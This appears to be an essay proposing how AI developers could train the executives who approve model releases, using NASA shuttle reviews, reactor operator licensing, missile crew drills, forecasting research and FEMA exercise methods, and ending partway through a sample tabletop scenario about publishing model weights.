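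### Flight readiness reviews and the launch poll

NASA flew the space shuttle from 1981 to 2011. Before each flight, managers held a flight readiness review, a series of meetings in which people at each level vouched for the work below them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes four levels:

1. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that the parts they were responsible for were ready.
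2. At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates.
3. At Level II, every part of the programme gave its endorsement to the programme manager.
4. At Level I, about two weeks before launch, NASA's head of space flight chaired the final review.

A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch and stayed on call until the crew had left the shuttle after landing. It met the day before launch to close any remaining work and hear about new problems.

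Launch teams also hold a poll, in which a coordinator asks each responsible person in turn for a "go" or "no go". Everyone has to answer aloud, so nobody can mistake silence for agreement. High winds stopped the launch of the shuttle Challenger on 27 January 1986. When the management team polled its members that day about trying again the next morning, nobody raised a concern about the booster rockets.

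### The eve of the Challenger launch

That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, but they stiffened in the cold. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared using a stiff seal to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had got past the first of the two seals in a joint. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

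The NASA managers responsible for the boosters objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled". Larry Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launch.

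Normally, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening its engineers tried to prove the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Lund later testified that the roles had "kind of switched" and that he should have noticed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible, because five of the joints held the next morning. The sixth leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

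The managers with the final say never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned the programme manager late that night about bad weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. He regarded the seals as a Level III problem that had been solved at that level. Senior managers also did not know that Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of the seals and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

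William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed to launch. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching. Each manager had a reason to rely on the one below, but the engineers' objection didn't reach the top.

Much of the readiness procedure could transfer to AI. The head of each evaluation team could certify in writing what the team tested and what it did not, and a meeting the day before release could deal with late results. But NASA followed its procedure for Challenger, and several inches of paperwork did not mention the O-rings. A poll could also miss a problem if it left out the people who knew most. In the telephone conference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's final recommendation,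 and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who did disagree, testified that nobody had polled him.

The burden of proof is easier to teach. An executive can learn to notice when people in a meeting have stopped asking for evidence that a model is safe and started asking the safety team to prove that it is dangerous. The team often can't prove this, especially if the danger is new. Lund missed this change despite years of experience with the usual burden of proof, so a written rule is probably not enough unless executives also practice applying it under pressure.

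### Columbia and the Mission Management Team

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue them. During re-entry sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

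Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, although the shuttle's design requirements prohibited shedding any debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) found that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe. They needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before requesting the pictures. An AI safety team would be in the same position if it needed more testing time to establish a danger but had to establish the danger before it could get that time.

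By the time Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA had known for seventeen years that Morton Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching Challenger the night before the launch. That is long enough for most of the people who learned a lesson directly to move on, which is one argument for repeating the training.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an expanded training programme for the Mission Management Team, which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. The team was to face dangers "beyond launch and ascent", which implies that its earlier exercises had concentrated on the first minutes of a flight. Each scenario was to involve the possible loss of the shuttle or its crew, contain many unknowns, and require the team to bring in support from NASA centres and contractors in different places. People were similarly spread out before the Challenger accident,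 when the worried engineers were in Utah and the managers who approved the launch were in Florida.

NASA then ran simulations for the team, including some in which members had to judge damage to a shuttle in orbit, and taught them about group decision-making. An independent task group checked the work before Discovery flew in July 2005. According to btw.media, it judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight, including the one on training. Discovery's tank then shed another large piece of foam, which training managers could not have prevented, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

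There is only limited evidence that poor training contributed to Columbia's loss. One of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's investigators examined how the crew, flight controllers and launch controllers had prepared, and found several problems but judged none of them a cause. Other failures mattered too, including in safety analysis. The board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) criticises NASA's safety staff for often accepting critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. Even a well-trained executive would struggle if safety staff provided no useful analysis.

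These simulations are still the best model here for AI developers. They tested the managers themselves, with incomplete evidence and lives at stake, and made them find the right experts. An AI company could test its advisory group and chief executive in much the same way. Writing realistic scenarios would be harder for the company than it was for NASA, which knew how foam falls and how hot a wing gets, and could work out which kinds of damage were survivable.

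### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators who work the controls of US nuclear reactors and the senior operators who direct them. Candidates for either licence have to pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling simulated faults. Each licence applies only to a particular plant.

Most plants design their training by what the NRC calls a systems approach. It has five steps:

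1. Analyse the job and list its tasks.
2. Turn the tasks into statements of what a trained person should be able to do.
3. Build the training around those statements.
4. Test whether trainees can do each thing.
5. Watch how they perform in the real job, and revise the training.

An AI developer could apply this to an executive who approves releases. One task might be deciding what to do when a worrying test result arrives two days before launch. The trained executive should be able to ask how hard the testers tried, say which further test would settle the matter, and delay the launch if there is no time to run it. The company could build practice cases around those abilities and later check whether the executive used them in a real release. The first step, listing the tasks, is probably the most valuable, because without it the company can't know whether anybody is prepared for them.

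Licensed operators keep training for as long as they hold the job. eCFR's *Title 10*, the government's online copy of the rules, set these requirements in August 2026:

| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Work at the controls or direct those who do | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |
| Operating test | Every year |
| Practise 12 manoeuvres and emergencies, including start-up, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power | Every year |
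| Practise 15 others, including a misplaced control rod and a failed instrument | Every two years |
| Requalification programme with a comprehensive written examination | At most 24 months, then the next one begins |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

The two lists of manoeuvres and emergencies apply by default, but the NRC can approve a programme based on the systems approach instead. Operators can practise most of the events on a simulator whose controls are arranged like the plant's. Supervisors or trainers watch how they respond to emergencies, and operators who do badly go through an accelerated programme. The plant must keep each operator's examination answers and test results until the licence is renewed. The NRC may also give the examinations itself.

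An operator who falls below the minimum number of shifts can return to the controls only after the plant certifies that their qualifications are current and that they have worked 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant. This rule would be easy to adapt to AI releases. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can delegate a release decision. A similar rule would require the designee to have recently taken part in a release review, or to sit through one under supervision before deciding alone.

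In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after operators misread their instruments and cut back its emergency cooling. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce the combination of readings they saw that morning. NRC rules requiring simulator training and operating tests on simulators took effect in May 1987, eight years after the accident (Federal Register, 1994).

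The rules may soon change again. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of an overhaul ordered by President Trump. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* confirms that the proposal affects the operator rules, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final version. A separate set of rules for new kinds of reactor, published in March 2026, keeps many of the existing requirements. Operators must still take a requalification exam at least every 24 months, and the plant must let the NRC review the exam papers and send someone to observe (eCFR).

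AI has no equivalent of this system, in which an outside body can see the examination, attend it and refuse to renew a licence. But the NRC's operator licences do not cover the executives who decide whether to build a reactor or restart an old one, whose job is closest to that of a chief executive approving a model. Operators mostly recognise a condition and follow a procedure for it. They can also usually shut the reactor down, which stops the chain reaction, although the reactor still needs cooling. A company that has published a model's weights cannot shut the model down. Operator training is therefore a better guide for the staff who monitor a hosted model and can switch it off than for the executives who release it.

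### Missile crews

Two-officer crews control the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missiles, working 24-hour shifts in underground launch centres. New officers take a course in California and then train at their own base, where evaluators watch them in a simulator before a commander certifies them for duty. At the time of the 2014 scandal, certified officers had classes, a simulator session and written tests every month.

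In the simulator, a crew receives a coded message, checks that it is genuine, and goes through the launch steps. Neither officer can launch alone, and normally a second crew in another launch centre must also act. Crews also practise handling faults such as fires and power failures. They repeat the launch steps so often that they should be able to carry them out correctly in minutes, even when tired and frightened.

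This training prepares missile crews to carry out a launch order, not to judge whether it is right. They must verify that the order is authentic, but the president alone decides whether to give it. In 1973, Major Harold Hering asked during his training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Missile drills are a better model for carrying out a decision to stop an AI system than for deciding whether to release one. An advisory group that processed approvals as smoothly as a missile crew would be useless, but the staff who would shut down a fleet of agents, cancel their passwords and preserve the logs could practise until they can do it at any hour. A company could also require two people for any step that nobody can reverse, such as uploading a model's weights to a public site. This would prevent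 accidents and impulsive acts by one person, but it wouldn't stop two people from carrying out a bad decision by the chief executive.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test. Investigators looking into drug use had found that officers were texting each other answers. The Air Force first named 34 officers as having cheated or known about it. By the end of the month the number was 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers.

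Most of the officers could probably have reached the 90 per cent pass mark without cheating. The Air Force retested its launch officers at all three missile bases within days, and about 96 per cent passed. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded after visiting the bases that officers had cheated to get 100 per cent. Commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so a score of 95 could hurt an officer's career.

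Commanders rewarded perfect scores, which made the scores useless for finding out who understood the job. An honest officer with 93 looked worse than a colleague who had copied the answers. When everyone answered a question correctly, the results no longer showed whether crews found the subject difficult and needed to be taught it again. Officers also had a strong reason to hide the gaps in their knowledge that training is supposed to find. The Air Force later made the tests pass/fail and gave more weight to simulator work. Nine commanders at the base lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned, although investigators did not find that they had taken part in the cheating.

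AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. If a company tested its executives every quarter with errors planted in a safety case, and reported the scores to the board that sets their bonuses, an assistant who had seen the answers would soon share them. A chief executive who did badly might also stop the tests, which no missile officer could do. It would be safer to use the results only to choose further training, with a minimum standard for anybody who approves an irreversible release. An outside examiner should keep the questions. The nuclear rules include a separate section on the integrity of examinations, although the threat of losing a licence also gives operators a motive to cheat.

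Pass-or-fail tests hide the difference between someone who barely passed and someone who did very well. The examiner can keep the detailed answers for teaching and tell managers only who passed. Deciding what to do when a chief executive fails is harder. A plant can take an operator off shift and retrain them, but a company would need someone, most obviously the board, with the authority to take a release decision away from its most powerful employee.

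### Failures that no scenario contains

A reactor simulator is based on known physics. If a pipe breaks, engineers can calculate how fast the water escapes and how the instruments will respond, so the simulator can show trainees something close to the real event. Nobody can calculate in the same way what a new AI model will do when a million people start using it. A simulated release can include only the failures its writers thought of or took from earlier models. In early 2026, OpenAI's engineers could have rehearsed for a leaked password and still been unprepared for agents that rebuilt their own message board.

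A simulator can be incomplete even when the physics is known. The physics of the Three Mile Island accident was not new, but the people who built the simulator had not programmed it to show the accident's combination of readings. AI developers have a worse version of this problem because they lack a reliable theory they could use to identify what they have left out.

A launch also uses a vehicle that engineers have tested, often over many flights. Challenger had already flown nine times. But those flights covered a limited range of conditions, and Boisjoly objected that the next one would be outside it. When the NASA managers asked him to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data. Similar data is often missing when a new AI model is released, because the model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and its users will try things that the testers did not. The executives who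 approve it should expect to hear "we have no data on that" often, and they need practice at deciding what to do next.

Drills with a correct answer work well for tasks such as revoking access, where the right steps are known. An AI company's training for the release decision should include cases where the evidence stays unclear and the experts disagree, as in the simulations NASA gave its Mission Management Team. Those cases can teach people to ask for missing evidence and to recognise when they are outside what anyone has tested, but they can't show people the particular failure that a new model will produce.

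### Safety records as evidence

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, which is only weak evidence that the new training worked. Before the training, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If that risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 per cent. NASA also redesigned the tank, inspected the heat shield in orbit and planned rescue flights, any of which could have reduced the risk more than the training did.

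The record before Challenger was even easier to misread. Mulloy cited 24 successful flights when he argued with Thiokol. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 24 successes are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 12 per cent on each flight. An AI company that has released 24 models without a catastrophe can be no more confident than that from its record alone, and should probably be less confident, because successive models differ more than shuttle flights did.

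Nuclear power has a longer record, but much else changed in the years after Three Mile Island. Plants got simulators, better instruments and better emergency procedures, and the industry set up its own body to inspect them. If accidents became rarer, the record alone cannot show how much the examinations or the yearly practice contributed. Missile crews have no comparable record, because none has ever received a real order to launch. The Air Force can count how often crews perform the steps correctly in a simulator, but such scores can mislead, as test scores did at Malmstrom, where officers cheated.

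## Training judgement about rare and uncertain outcomes

An executive who misjudges the risk of an AI release may not find out for years, whereas a reactor operator who mishandles a fault on a simulator finds out within minutes. Experience alone will therefore teach the executive little. A company can still train this kind of judgement, but it has to create feedback that the job doesn't provide.

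### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition: there must be regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal". The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors of judgement. Nurses who care for very sick newborns can meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise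 is real but emerges only under particular conditions.

Deployment decisions only partly meet the first condition. Evaluation results are cues, but a new model may go wrong without showing the warning signs seen in earlier models. Serious incidents are also rare. Kahneman and Klein consider it hard to predict which borrowers will default, because few do, even though a bank can study thousands of past loans. Banks now largely use statistical formulas to make these predictions, but a formula needs many similar cases, and AI developers have too few serious incidents to build one.

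The second condition is harder to meet, because the result of a decision may come late or never. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an executive who expects no serious incidents, and who also influences which incidents staff class as serious, will tend to see that expectation confirmed. An executive who expects trouble and orders better safeguards may prevent the trouble and therefore seem alarmist.

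An experienced executive's feeling that a release is safe is weak evidence, however strong the feeling. Confidence often depends on whether the information fits into a consistent story, and flimsy evidence can fit very well when it is repetitive.

Skill also varies between tasks within one job. A security engineer who has dealt with 500 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and learned within a day how each turned out, can probably judge the next attempt reliably, but has had no such practice at judging whether the model would help somebody build a weapon. Kahneman and Klein warn that neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where the expertise ends.

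### A good record by luck

Suppose a board estimates the risk of a serious incident at 5 per cent per release, but the true risk is 15 per cent. Over 20 independent releases, the board expects one incident on average. At the true risk, there is a 4 per cent chance of no incidents and a 14 per cent chance of exactly one. The board therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing no more incidents than it expected, even though its estimate was too low by a factor of three.

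| Releases | Incidents the board expects | Chance of seeing no more than that if the true risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 1.5% |

A company with four major releases a year would need fifteen years to reach the last row. Errors in estimating rarer incidents are even harder to detect. If the board put the chance of an incident at 1 per cent per release and the true chance were 3 per cent, twenty releases would still pass without an incident more than half the time. Real releases also share staff, code and safeguards, so they are not independent, and twenty of them provide less information than the table implies.

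A good record is still some evidence of a low incident rate. A board that began by thinking rates of 5 and 15 per cent per release equally likely should, after at most one incident in 20 releases, put the chance that the higher rate is correct at about one in five. But its members may take the record as proof of their own good judgement, which Kahneman and Klein call an illusion of skill.

### Calibration and the Brier score

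Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated executive gives each of fifty events a 20 per cent chance, about ten should happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result across a set of yes-or-no questions, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

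Suppose that three executives forecast which of ten safeguards will fail during a week of deliberate attacks, and two fail.

| Executive | Forecasts of failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all ten | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four, including the two that failed, and 5% for the rest | 0.10 |
| Chloe | 90% for the same four as Ben, and 10% for the rest | 0.17 |

Ana was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts didn't distinguish between the safeguards, so they would not help anyone decide which ones to fix. Ben narrowed the search to four safeguards and was honest about his doubts. Chloe suspected the same four but was so sure of them that she scored worse than Ana.

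Brier scores give forecasters little useful feedback when events are rare. In the board's case, forecasting 5 per cent when the true risk is 15 per cent worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while one incident more or less in 20 releases changes the score by 0.045. Executives need practice on events that happen often enough for their mistakes to show in their scores.

### The Good Judgment Project

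Much of the best evidence on forecasting practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Forecasters who did well tended to keep doing well, so luck cannot explain all the differences between them. The better ones scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Forecasters who were trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasoning were also more accurate.

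Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested the training in all four years. They randomly assigned volunteers to training or a control group and offered them 100 to 150 questions a year. The training, which took less than an hour, taught people to start from the base rate (how often similar events have happened), adjust for new evidence, average independent estimates and look out for common biases. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than the control group's, which would turn a score of 0.20 into one between 0.18 and 0.19. That gain is small, but very good for such short training. Chang and colleagues also found that practice improved accuracy, largely independently of cognitive ability.

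The benefit lasted beyond the lesson, since each tournament ran for about nine months, but the forecasters kept practising and could see their scores. An executive who takes the same course and then makes no forecasts for a year may retain much less of the benefit. The comparison also includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and they were probably more motivated than the average board member.

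Earlier research on debiasing, or training people out of predictable errors, helps explain which parts of training matter. Chang and colleagues conclude in their review of this research that telling people about biases is the cheapest method and the least effective. Teaching a procedure works better, such as looking for reasons why the opposite conclusion might be true. Feedback also helps, but is unlikely to be enough without practice. Many of these experiments tested students once, after a lesson of 10 or 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether the gains last. Intelligence is not enough to prevent overconfidence either. A short talk on cognitive bias would therefore be a poor way to prepare even a very intelligent chief executive.

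The gains are less certain to carry over to AI. The tournament questions were resolved within months, and many concerned things with a long history, such as wars and elections. The volunteers could not influence the answers and usually had no reason to prefer one, whereas an executive forecasting the safety of their own company's model badly wants a particular answer. The habits that Chang and colleagues taught probably help people predict evaluation results and ordinary incidents, which also become known soon. There is much less reason to think they help with catastrophes that have never happened.

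### Specialists who underestimated AI

Expertise in AI has not been enough to forecast AI well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). For the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel predicted the best score any model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

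A reader's comment on the Institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 beat the 2026 forecast by solving only about three more than expected. But a different test gave a similar result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement put it at 3.1 hours.

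Errors like these affect safety directly. A company that expects a dangerous ability in two years will plan its safeguards for then. If the ability arrives sooner, the company may have to decide on a release with half of those safeguards missing.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that the leaders of AI companies mostly expected progress too soon. They predicted things within six months that took between six and eighteen. Teaching every executive to expect faster progress could make some of them less accurate, so each person needs their own forecasting scores to know whether they expect progress too early or too late.

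Todd, a member of the Institute's panel, scored his own forecasts and found that most of the early ones had predicted slower progress than occurred. He had assumed that a recent speed-up in AI might fade, and often set his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. He writes that his forecasts improved after he corrected this. This is one person's account of himself, but a company would hope to see the same improvement from regular scoring.

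The misses also raise a doubt about the Good Judgment Project's main lesson, which is to start from historical base rates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), some experts regard the misses as one large mistake, because progress on different AI tests tends to move together. Others suspect that starting from base rates works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere. Until this is settled, executives could make two estimates for each question about capabilities, one from past frequencies and one from the current trend, and see over a year which deserves more weight.

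### Premortems

A premortem is a short exercise in imagining failure before it happens. Kahneman and Klein describe the version that Klein developed:

1. The team describes its plan.
2. Everyone imagines that the plan has gone ahead and been a disaster.
3. Each person takes two minutes to write down all the reasons why.
4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

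The method makes criticism part of the task, so nobody has to be disloyal to offer it. Kahneman and Klein recommend it partly because organisations gradually suppress doubts as they commit to a plan. Having the leader speak first helps if the leader admits to a serious worry. If the chief executive offers something trivial, others may not read out their most serious reasons, so the facilitator should also collect the written lists.

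Premortems are popular, but the evidence for them is narrow. The idea rests on a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington of prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. As Kahneman and Klein summarise it, people can generate more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. More criticisms are not necessarily better ones, and they don't necessarily lead to a better decision. A long list could also make a safe release look dangerous.

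Staff should therefore check the reasons afterwards. If someone writes "we tested an old version of the filter", an engineer can find out in an afternoon whether that is true. Staff can turn "users found a way round the biology safeguards in the first month" into a forecast, with a probability from each person and a date for settling it. The exercise takes perhaps half an hour, so even modest evidence is enough to justify it for any major release, though, like a launch poll, it works only if the right people are there.

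### A monthly practice programme

No AI developer is known to train its executives this way, so the following programme is a proposal based on the evidence above. Decision makers would forecast about ten events a month, chosen because their outcomes will be known soon.

| Example question | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|
| Will the new model pass the internal hacking test on its first run? | Within days |
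| Will outside testers get round the biology safeguards within two weeks? | Within two weeks |
| Will staff log more than three moderate or serious incidents in the 30 days after release? | After a month |
| If we release with the current filter, will we have to change it within 60 days? | After two months |

Someone outside the launch team should write the questions and exact rules for settling them, then later apply those rules without consulting the forecasters. This guards against the mistake of the typhoid doctor, who infected patients while examining them and took their illness as proof that his predictions were right. Each executive privately gives a probability and a one-sentence reason before seeing anyone else's. The group then discusses the question, and members may revise their forecasts. If the company strengthens a safeguard because of a forecast, the question no longer describes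 the same situation and should not count.

At the end of each month, everyone receives their Brier score and a table showing how often events happened at each probability they had given. An executive who gives five events a month a 5 per cent chance will have made 60 such forecasts after a year. If 15 per cent of those events actually happen, the table will almost certainly show the error, whereas it would take fifteen years to detect it as reliably from a record of releases. Forecasts about the same model tend to be wrong together, so it may take longer than a year, but this is still much faster than relying on releases.

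A forecasting score means little without something to compare it with. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. A company should therefore score both rules and the group's median alongside each executive, so that executives can learn whether their forecasts are any better than predicting no change.

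AI forecasters offer another comparison at little cost. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. These systems may do worse on the questions that matter most here. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier they were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what will happen if a company releases a model, and that they too have underestimated AI progress. Asking a model to forecast the results of its own safety tests would also be unwise.

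Forecasts can be useful even when nobody can score them soon. In a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters received hypothetical evaluation results and predicted how much AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society (METR, 2025). Executives could do the same with an invented result for their next model. They could then discuss their largest disagreements before a real result arrives, and use them in scenario practice.

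The forecasts take less than an hour a month, at five minutes a question. The scores should go to the executive and a coach, but should not affect pay, given what happened at Malmstrom.

### From frequent events to rare harms

Practice on frequent events can improve part of an estimate about a rare one. Suppose the feared event is a user getting serious help with a weapon. An executive might estimate a 60 per cent chance that somebody gets round the safeguards in the first month, a 30 per cent chance that monitoring then misses it for a week, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that this person is able and willing to cause mass harm. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 5,600.

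The executive can practise the first two kinds of estimate every month and get feedback on them. The third gets no such feedback, and if it is too low by a factor of ten, the final answer will be too. Splitting the problem up at least lets the board see that the third estimate is close to a guess, while the other two rest on a tested skill.

A good score on the first two does not justify trusting the third. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term catastrophic risks, so short-term accuracy could not be used to determine whose views were right. If an executive with excellent monthly scores puts the risk at 1 in 5,600, the board should still ask whether it would approve the release at 1 in 560.

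## Designing and running a rehearsal

A company can find out what its board would do with a worrying estimate two days before a launch by rehearsing a fictional release with the people who would make the decision. Monthly forecasts can improve an executive's estimates, but they don't show how the board would act on them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's manual for rehearsing disasters, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), offers a method for these rehearsals that a company can adapt.

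### Discussing a stop and carrying one out

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an invented, unfolding scenario, and participants discuss it and make decisions. In a drill, staff carry out a single operation and observers measure the result against a standard. FEMA also describes functional exercises, in which managers work in real time under realistic pressure but usually only simulate moving people and equipment.

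A tabletop exercise suits a board because it can show whether directors understand the evidence and who they think has the authority to stop a release. It does not test whether the stop works. If a director says "we would just cancel the upload", the others may accept this and move on without checking it.

Before an open-weight release, engineers could test whether they can stop the upload by sending a dummy file, as large as the real weights, to a private page. A director orders a halt without warning, and an observer times how long the transfer continues after the order and checks whether a complete copy was uploaded. The company might learn that the only engineer with the password is on holiday, or that an engineer mistook the order for a scam. For a hosted model, staff could test the rollback by returning a small group of accounts to the previous version and checking that those customers'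 software still works.

After a company makes a model's weights public, the only response it can still practise is taking down the download page. FEMA says clear procedures should be in place before a drill, so a company that has not decided who may order a stop should hold a discussion to settle that first.

### The procedure

1. Choose one decision and the skill to test. The decision should be one that the company expects to face. FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable and time-bound, and gives the example of city staff who must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. A board's objective could be to work out, within ten minutes, what an unclear test result leaves open.
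2. Cast the people who really hold the authority. The chief executive and the directors play themselves. Staff play everyone outside the room, such as a rival, the press and the site that would host the weights.
3. Write the injects, which are the new pieces of information that players receive during the exercise. For each, note the time, the sender, the receiver, the message, the response you expect and the objective it serves. Prepare a few contingency injects in case the players miss something on which the rest depends.
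4. Appoint observers who know the subject and do not work for the players. Give them a form that lists what to record.
5. Run the exercise. The facilitator presents each inject and keeps the discussion on the objectives. If the players act sooner than the planners expected, the observers note the time and let them carry on.
6. Score the observers' records against the objectives, after a short discussion with the players while they still remember their reasons.
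7. Assign each fix to a named person with a deadline, and track it until it is finished.
8. Repeat with a different scenario to find out whether the fixes worked.

FEMA considers the early and frequent involvement of senior leaders the key to any exercise programme. At an AI company, the senior leaders are also the people being tested. They can choose which decision to rehearse and set aside the time, but they should not see the injects in advance. In FEMA's method the planners usually do not play, and an AI company should follow this rule strictly, because a chief of staff who wrote the scenario would find it hard to keep it from the chief executive.

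Busy directors will offer to send deputies. A deputy who would make the real decision in the director's absence should also take part in the rehearsal. At OpenAI, that would include the chief executive's designee. If the deputy has no such authority, it is better to postpone the rehearsal, because it would otherwise test the wrong person.

Every document and message should be labeled as part of an exercise, as FEMA recommends. Without a label, a leaked memo about a dangerous test result could alarm customers, or an engineer could mistake a practice order for a genuine one and cancel a real release. The facilitator also needs a way to call off the exercise if a real incident begins.

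Companies will probably find the seventh step the hardest, because the exercise is over by then and everyone is busy. FEMA's example of a fix is a seminar to clarify who does what after a chemical spill. The deadline for choosing whom to invite to the seminar is two weeks after the deadline for finishing the plans. A seminar is also a weak fix, because people forget it or leave the company. A two-person rule built into the upload software would protect the company even if nobody remembered the exercise.

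### Seventy-two hours before publishing the weights

Suppose an invented company will publish its newest model's weights at noon on Friday. The upload starts automatically unless somebody cancels it. The board has seven members, including the chief executive. Under the company's rules, a model must not give usable help with a certain dangerous biology task in more than 5 per cent of trials. Any director may halt a release for seven days without asking the others, but that clause is deep in the rules and nobody has ever used it.

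The exercise squeezes the 72 hours into a three-hour meeting.

| Hours left | Inject | Who receives it | What observers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | The board papers report that the model has passed every test | All seven | Each director's written answer to "Who can stop this release?" |
| 60 | A late test finds dangerous success in 12 of 200 trials. The summary calls this "marginally above the limit". | All seven | Private estimates, then whether anyone asks what the result leaves open |
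| 44 | A rival launches a model of similar ability, and reporters ask whether the company has fallen behind | All seven | Whether anyone asks if the rival published its weights |
| 30 | A junior evaluator writes that the software that graded the answers may have misjudged some of them | One director, by email | Whether the director tells the others, and how soon |
| 20 | The chief executive is on a long flight and out of reach | The other six, as the chief executive leaves the room | Whether they act or wait |
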